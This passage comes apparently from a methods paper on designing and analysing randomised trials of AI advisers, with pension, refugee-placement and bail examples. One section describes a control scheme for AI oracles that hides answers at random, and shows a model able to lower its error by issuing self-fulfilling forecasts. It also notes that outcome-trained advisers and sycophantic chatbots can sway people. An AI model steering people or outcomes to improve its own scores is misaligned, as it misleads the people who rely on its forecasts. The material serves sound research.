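| Always-takers only | −3.7 (7.8) | −5.3 (3.2) | 0 |
| Never-takers only | −19.6 (14.7) | 0 | +2.2 (2.6) |
| Both | −16.8 (16.1) | −5.8 (3.3) | +2.5 (2.7) |

These are changes in the hospitalisation rate in percentage points, with posterior standard deviations (the Bayesian counterpart of standard errors) in brackets. Hirano and colleagues prefer the second row because physicians may have taken other precautions with the always-takers. In that row, the reminder helps the always-takers at least as much as the compliers, although it didn't change whether the always-takers got the vaccine. The always-takers make up 19% of patients and account for about 70% of the reduction in hospital visits. According to an earlier analysis of the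 trial, greater use of the vaccine was the most likely explanation for the reduction, but Hirano and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the vaccine in these data is extremely weak.

The second row depends heavily on their statistical model. Vaccinated patients whose physicians received the reminder are a mixture of compliers and always-takers, and the data show only their combined hospitalisation rate, about 7%. The model estimates a separate rate for each group using patients' age and lung disease, an assumed form for the relationship between these and hospitalisation, and a prior equivalent to 30 extra patients. Without these inputs, the estimates in the second row would be consistent with any effect on compliers from about −12 points to +6. The analysis also ignores that each physician had several patients, so the uncertainty is probably greater than it appears.

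With an AI adviser, the exclusion restriction is often more doubtful for never-takers than for always-takers. In the flu data, relaxing it for never-takers moves the estimate from −8.2 to −19.6, the opposite direction from relaxing it for always-takers. A single measure of sensitivity to exclusion would not show this difference.

Researchers can also estimate the direct effect on decliners using data from before the experiment, as Sawada did with microcredit. His method compares people's ranks. If the students who followed the timetable ranked in the top third last year, he would assume that without an invitation they would have ranked in the top third of the uninvited students this year. He would make the same assumption about the ranks of students who declined. The earlier measure can differ from the outcome, so researchers could use past test scores when the outcome is graduation. The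 assumption fails if students who follow timetables were about to improve anyway. When only invited people can get the treatment, the method gives the direct effect on decliners and the combined effect on followers, but it doesn't show how much of the followers' gain came from the timetable and how much from the conversation.

### Choosing a range for an adviser trained on outcomes

In all of these methods, the researcher chooses the range. A narrow range around zero is often reasonable if the treatment is using the adviser and the researcher wrote the email. It is hard to defend if the treatment is following the recommendation and the developer trained the adviser on outcomes, because such training makes direct effects more likely.

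If the adviser's reward is the outcome that researchers measure, the range should lean towards positive values instead of being centred on zero. If the reward is for accurate forecasts, the range needs to include both positive and negative values.

Duarte's limit on the share of people affected suits cases where direct effects are rare, such as when a few voters remember a message. But an adviser talks to everyone who opens it, which is 80% of invited students in the study-adviser example. A researcher could hardly defend a limit of 1% or 2% there.

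A limit on the size of the effect is easier to argue for. Suppose the conversation adds c points to every user's score, apart from the timetable. The ITT effect is 4 points and 40% of invited students follow the timetable, so the timetable's effect is

$$\frac{4 - 0.8c}{0.4} = 10 - 2c.$$

The breakdown value is 5 points per user. Contractor and Reyes's estimate of 0.41 standard deviations per user would also be about 5 points if exam scores had a standard deviation of 12, and that would reduce the timetable's effect to roughly zero. Their ITT effect shrank by nearly half within a week, so the benefit at an exam months later might be much smaller. But an adviser trained specifically to raise exam scores might teach better than the tools their students used. A range for c from 0 to 5 seems to me defensible only as a starting point, and it already allows the timetable's effect to be anything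 from 0 to 10 points.

Researchers also can't reuse a range for c with the next version of the adviser, because further training on exam results will probably have increased c. A narrow range is easiest to defend when a conversation can hardly affect the outcome, as with a small investor's return on a given share bought and sold at given times.

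## Experimental designs that separate the channels

An estimate that the timetable's effect is between 0 and 10 points is little help to a student deciding whether to follow it. The range is so wide because an invitation combines the email, the conversation and the recommendation. Researchers can narrow the range by randomising one of these and holding the others fixed.

| What the lottery decides | Channels it closes | Channels it leaves open |
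|---|---|---|
| Which recommendation users receive | The invitation, and any conversation that both groups share | Wording that changes with the recommendation |
| Whether the adviser recommends anything | The invitation, explanations, and the mood and expectations that come from talking to an AI | Regret or extra effort that comes from having a recommendation |
| The recommendation and its framing, separately | Framing effects that are the same for every recommendation | Framing that changes who follows |
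| Whether a decision-maker sees the recommendation, without the affected person knowing | Anything the adviser would have told that person | Other things the decision-maker does |
| Whether anyone sees the adviser's forecast | All influence, in the cases where nobody sees it | All of them, in the cases where people do |

### Different recommendations for people with the same adviser

If everyone has the adviser and only its recommendation varies, the invitation can't bias the comparison. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment like this with 400 employees in South Korea who can choose the investments in their workplace pensions. The employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their choices. A small bonus depended on simulated returns.

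A lottery gave each person one of two fixed recommendations. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 60% of the balance into high-risk products, and the conservative one, from GPT-4o, put in 20%. To measure how far people followed, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio p on a line running from the conservative recommendation $r^C$ (position 0) to the aggressive one $r^A$ (position 1):

$$a(p) = \frac{(r^A - r^C)\cdot(p - r^C)}{\lVert r^A - r^C\rVert^2}.$$

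The two groups' final portfolios were 0.37 apart on this line (95% interval 0.30 to 0.43), so 37% of the difference between the recommendations passed through to people's choices.

| | Aggressive minus conservative recommendation | Effect on final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, in percentage points | 3.12 | 1.22 (0.13) |
| Volatility, in percentage points | 6.26 | 2.15 (0.27) |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.071 | +0.012 (0.012) |

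The figures in brackets are standard errors. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of risk-adjusted performance, is the return above a safe rate divided by volatility. The recommendations changed how much risk people took, with no detectable difference in risk-adjusted performance.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards it, on average by about half of the suggested change. But everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have revised after simply looking at the products again, or whether either recommendation was better than none.

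The exclusion restriction holds here because Choi and colleagues calculated return and volatility from the portfolio, so the recommendation could affect them only by changing the portfolio. This requires D to describe the whole portfolio. If D recorded only whether someone revised, a person who would revise after either recommendation would have D = 1 both times, but would take more risk after one recommendation than after the other.

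This problem also arises with real outcomes. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 refugee cases that Swiss officials placed in one of 26 cantons. The officials' software recommended a canton, and a lottery decided whether an algorithm chose that canton to raise employment or it was drawn at random under the same quotas. Over three years, the algorithm's recommendations raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%. They raised the share of cases placed in the algorithm's chosen canton by 88 points, so the local average treatment effect of placement there is 2.5 points.

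Bansak and colleagues point out that exclusion could still fail. Suppose the algorithm recommends canton A but an official overrides it and chooses B, and the refugee would have gone to C under the random procedure. D is 0 either way because it records only whether the refugee went to A, but B and C may offer different chances of work.

Officials overrode only about 3.5% of the algorithm's recommendations, so this can't matter much. Even if every override changed employment by 10 points in the same direction, the bias would be 0.035 × 10 / 0.88 = 0.4 points. An experiment with two revision timetables would be more vulnerable, because half of the study adviser's users ignore its timetable and some of them might have followed the other one.

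### An adviser that recommends nothing

Researchers can compare a recommendation with none by giving the comparison group a placebo adviser, which talks for as long and in the same tone but doesn't recommend anything. Suppose the university invites a third group of students to use an adviser that explains the course material without offering a timetable. As before, 80% of invited students use their adviser, and 40% of those invited to the full version keep to its timetable. The next table shows the average scores under the three possibilities that the original experiment couldn't distinguish.

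| Value of conversation per user | Value of timetable per follower | Not invited | Placebo adviser | Full adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| 7.5 | −5 | 60 | 66 | 64 |

Subtracting the placebo group's average from the full group's and dividing by 0.4 gives 10, 5 and −5, the timetable's true effect in each row. (Strictly, this is its effect on students who also have the conversation.)

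The two advisers have to match closely. If students get bored with the placebo adviser and its conversations are worth 1 point less per user, the timetable's estimated effect rises by 0.8 × 1 / 0.4 = 2 points.

The placebo also has to be a conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who spent the same time writing a journal on the same topics, and found that the chatbot improved well-being. If the placebo were a leaflet or a writing exercise, researchers would mistakenly attribute that improvement to the recommendation.

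The topic of the control conversation matters too. The hobby conversations in Luettgau and colleagues' trial matched the advice conversations in length and used the same model, but people in the advice groups spent 20 minutes thinking about a personal problem. That alone could explain why they felt slightly worse immediately afterwards.

Researchers can measure the effect of talking to an AI adviser by adding a group with no adviser. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks, while the others only completed surveys at the start and end. Comparing the neutral-AI group with the no-AI group shows the effect of the conversations, and comparing the sycophantic-AI group with the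 neutral-AI group shows the added effect of sycophancy.

An ordinary chatbot isn't a placebo for an AI adviser, because it will also make recommendations unless its developer prevents it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two specialised assistants that help patients prepare to see a doctor with a control chatbot that had minimal instructions. Patients who used the specialised assistants were more likely to feel prepared. This is good evidence that the specialised design helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a recommendation, because the control chatbot could also give advice.

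Many students will ask the placebo adviser what they should do, and its refusal to recommend anything may annoy them or make them trust its explanations less.

### Two lotteries at once

A factorial design randomises the recommendation and its framing separately. In the pension experiment, half of each group also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 0.32 without the paragraph and 0.41 with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.22, so the explanation could have increased pass-through by as much as two-thirds. Factorial experiments need large samples to detect such interactions.

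The analysis is harder when people can decline what each lottery offers. Kormos, Lieli and Huber (2024), in *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup*, study experiments with two instruments and two treatments, using an earlier experiment that offered first-year college students tutoring, financial incentives, both or neither. In discussing earlier work by Blackwell, they explain that researchers can estimate how the two treatments interact among people who respond to both offers if each offer affects take-up of only its own treatment.

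This condition will often fail with AI advice. Suppose one lottery offers students a timetable and another offers a conversation with the adviser. A good conversation may persuade more students to keep to the timetable, in which case offering the conversation also affects take-up of the timetable.

For example, suppose 20% of students keep to the timetable whenever they are offered it, and gain 8 points from doing so. Another 20% keep to it only if they are also offered the conversation, and gain 2 points. Among students not offered the conversation, the Wald ratio for the timetable is 8. Among those offered it, the ratio is (0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.4 = 5. The ratio is lower only because the conversation changes who keeps to the timetable; the timetable's effect on each student is the same.

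Kormos and colleagues also allow for people who would accept one treatment on its own but turn it down when offered both. A student might drop the timetable because the chatbot seems like enough help. Their analysis of the tutoring experiment suggests such people exist. When they do, researchers can generally only bound the interaction, unless everyone gains equally from each treatment.

A simpler approach is to randomise the framing only among people who are certain to see it. Choi and colleagues did this by putting the framing paragraph on the same screen as the recommendation.

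### Keeping the affected person unaware

The trial of risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, closed the direct channel by giving advice to judges and measuring what arrestees did. At a first hearing, the judge usually chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. Court staff scored every arrestee's risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A formula turned the scores into a recommendation. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation.

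This is a single-blind design, since the judge knew whether there was a printout and the arrestee presumably didn't. Imai and colleagues argue that arrestees wouldn't care about the printout and might not know of it, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption fails if a judge tells the arrestee about the recommendation and the arrestee behaves differently as a result. That is less likely in the Utah trial described in *Triage Score* (2026), where judges made the first decision from paper files without a live hearing. In both designs, judges can still respond to a score by changing the other conditions of release.

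Blinding protects the exclusion restriction, but the instrument must still change the treatment. In the first 1,891 cases, the printout hardly changed the use of cash bail.

| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| All cases: new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Cash bail recommended: cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond recommended: cash bail | 15% | 11% |

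Dividing the change in new crime by the change in cash bail gives about −1.7, which would mean each additional use of cash bail prevented 1.7 arrestees from committing a new crime. That is impossible, since each decision applies to one arrestee. The bottom two rows, calculated from Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, show that this happened because the recommendations made judges harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and the changes almost cancelled out. Researchers can see this only because staff calculated a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

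Judges who see scores in half of their cases may decide the other half differently too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how this exposure could bias the estimates. The hospital experiment guarded against the same problem by randomising doctors before patients.

Researchers can't use single-blinding when they measure users' own outcomes, because a user, such as a student, has to read the adviser's messages to follow them.

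Researchers can still keep students from knowing which of two advisers is the experimental one, and examiners from knowing which students had either adviser. In the Swiss trial, neither officials nor refugees knew which procedure had produced a recommendation. Hiding the source of advice stops people from reacting to the source, but they can still react to the advice itself.

### Forecasts that nobody sees

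Researchers can separate an adviser's foresight from its influence by recording every forecast and withholding a random share of them. In the licensing-exam example, the forecasts' accuracy would fall from 60% to 50% among candidates who received nothing from the adviser, which would show that the adviser has no foresight.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed withholding answers as a safety measure for "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. Occasionally and at random, the system's answer o stays hidden, and an automatic process later compares it with the true value F. The system's reward is

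$$R = I_E \, S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. Answers that people read earn nothing, so the system gains nothing by influencing its readers. Its best answer is the average value of F when nobody sees the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. As training continued, the error fell to zero when the forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published.

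A network trained on the published cases could also reduce its error to zero by forecasting 10.5 for the same company, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. But readers would learn little from the forecast about how the company would have done on its own.

Cases where the forecast is hidden measure the adviser's foresight only if nothing else from the adviser reaches the person. If the university hides the forecast but lets the student keep talking to the adviser, the conversation can still change the result. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version of the oracle that hides answers only in its planning model. This may remove the incentive to manipulate people, but it gives researchers no hidden cases to study.

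Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer stays hidden, because the second answer could influence the result. Students could easily do this by opening another chatbot.

Withholding also has a statistical drawback. If the university hides 5% of 10,000 forecasts, it can measure their accuracy only to within about 4 percentage points.

Comparing outcomes under hidden and published forecasts gives only the total effect of publication. Researchers would still need something like a placebo adviser to separate the effects of changed decisions from direct effects.

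### Text that adapts to the recommendation

Randomising the recommendation can fail to separate the channels if the adviser writes its own text around it. Suppose a lottery tells the study adviser to recommend either timetable A, which spaces topics out, or timetable B, which covers one topic at a time. Neither is better than what students would do anyway. To argue for A, the adviser sets a few recall questions to show how quickly people forget, and answering them adds 3 points to every student's score. To argue for B, it writes a cheerful paragraph that has no effect on scores.

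If half of the students who are offered A keep to it, and nobody else does, the Wald ratio is 3 / 0.5 = 6 points in favour of a timetable that doesn't help. The lottery has randomised the text along with the recommendation. In the earlier notation, the conversation is now a function of the recommendation, s(r), and exclusion requires

$$Y(d, s(A)) = Y(d, s(B)).$$

Telling the adviser to change only the timetable may not be enough. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which uses a language model to write biographies of political candidates, warns that instructions to change one concept can also change others that usually appear with it. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) gives the example of social media posts with and without profanity, which may also differ in topic.

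The text in the pension experiment also adapted, because each portfolio came with its own explanatory paragraph. The text couldn't bias the effects on return and volatility, because those outcomes depended only on the portfolio. It would have mattered if the outcome had been how confident people felt about retirement.

The safest solution is to give both groups the same wording, so that only the timetable differs. If the university wants to keep a free conversation, the adviser can explain the material before the lottery picks a timetable, so that the conversation can't adapt to the result. The software then sends the timetable in a standard message and closes the chat. Because students can't ask questions about the timetable, fewer of them may keep to it.

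Researchers can also write several explanations in advance and assign them by a second lottery. They can then compare A with B among students who read the same explanation, as long as each explanation makes sense with either timetable.

Statistical adjustment after the experiment is less secure than separating the channels by design. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes a way to remove the overlap between the feature of interest and the rest of a text. But in a conversation, the text also depends on each student's replies, which may depend on the recommendation. Adjusting for those replies would then mean controlling for something the lottery affected.

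Holding the wording constant matters most when the developer has trained the adviser on outcomes, because the adviser may have learned which explanations raise scores when paired with each recommendation.

### Reporting a package

Sometimes none of these designs is possible, for example when a company controls the adviser and lets researchers randomise only the invitation. The main result should then be the ITT effect, which doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. Bansak and colleagues used the ITT effect as their primary estimate even though officials accepted about 97% of recommendations.

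If researchers also want an effect per user, they should describe it as the combined effect of the encouragement and the adviser, as Sawada does with the offer and the treatment.

For the study adviser, the university could report that an invitation raised exam scores by 4 points on average, and that 80% of invited students used the adviser and 40% kept to its timetable. It could add that the package of email, conversation and timetable raised users' scores by 5 points, assuming that the email didn't affect students who never opened the adviser, but it shouldn't call this the effect of following AI advice. It should also give the text of the email, the version of the adviser, what the developer trained it to maximise, and which other AI tools the control group could use.
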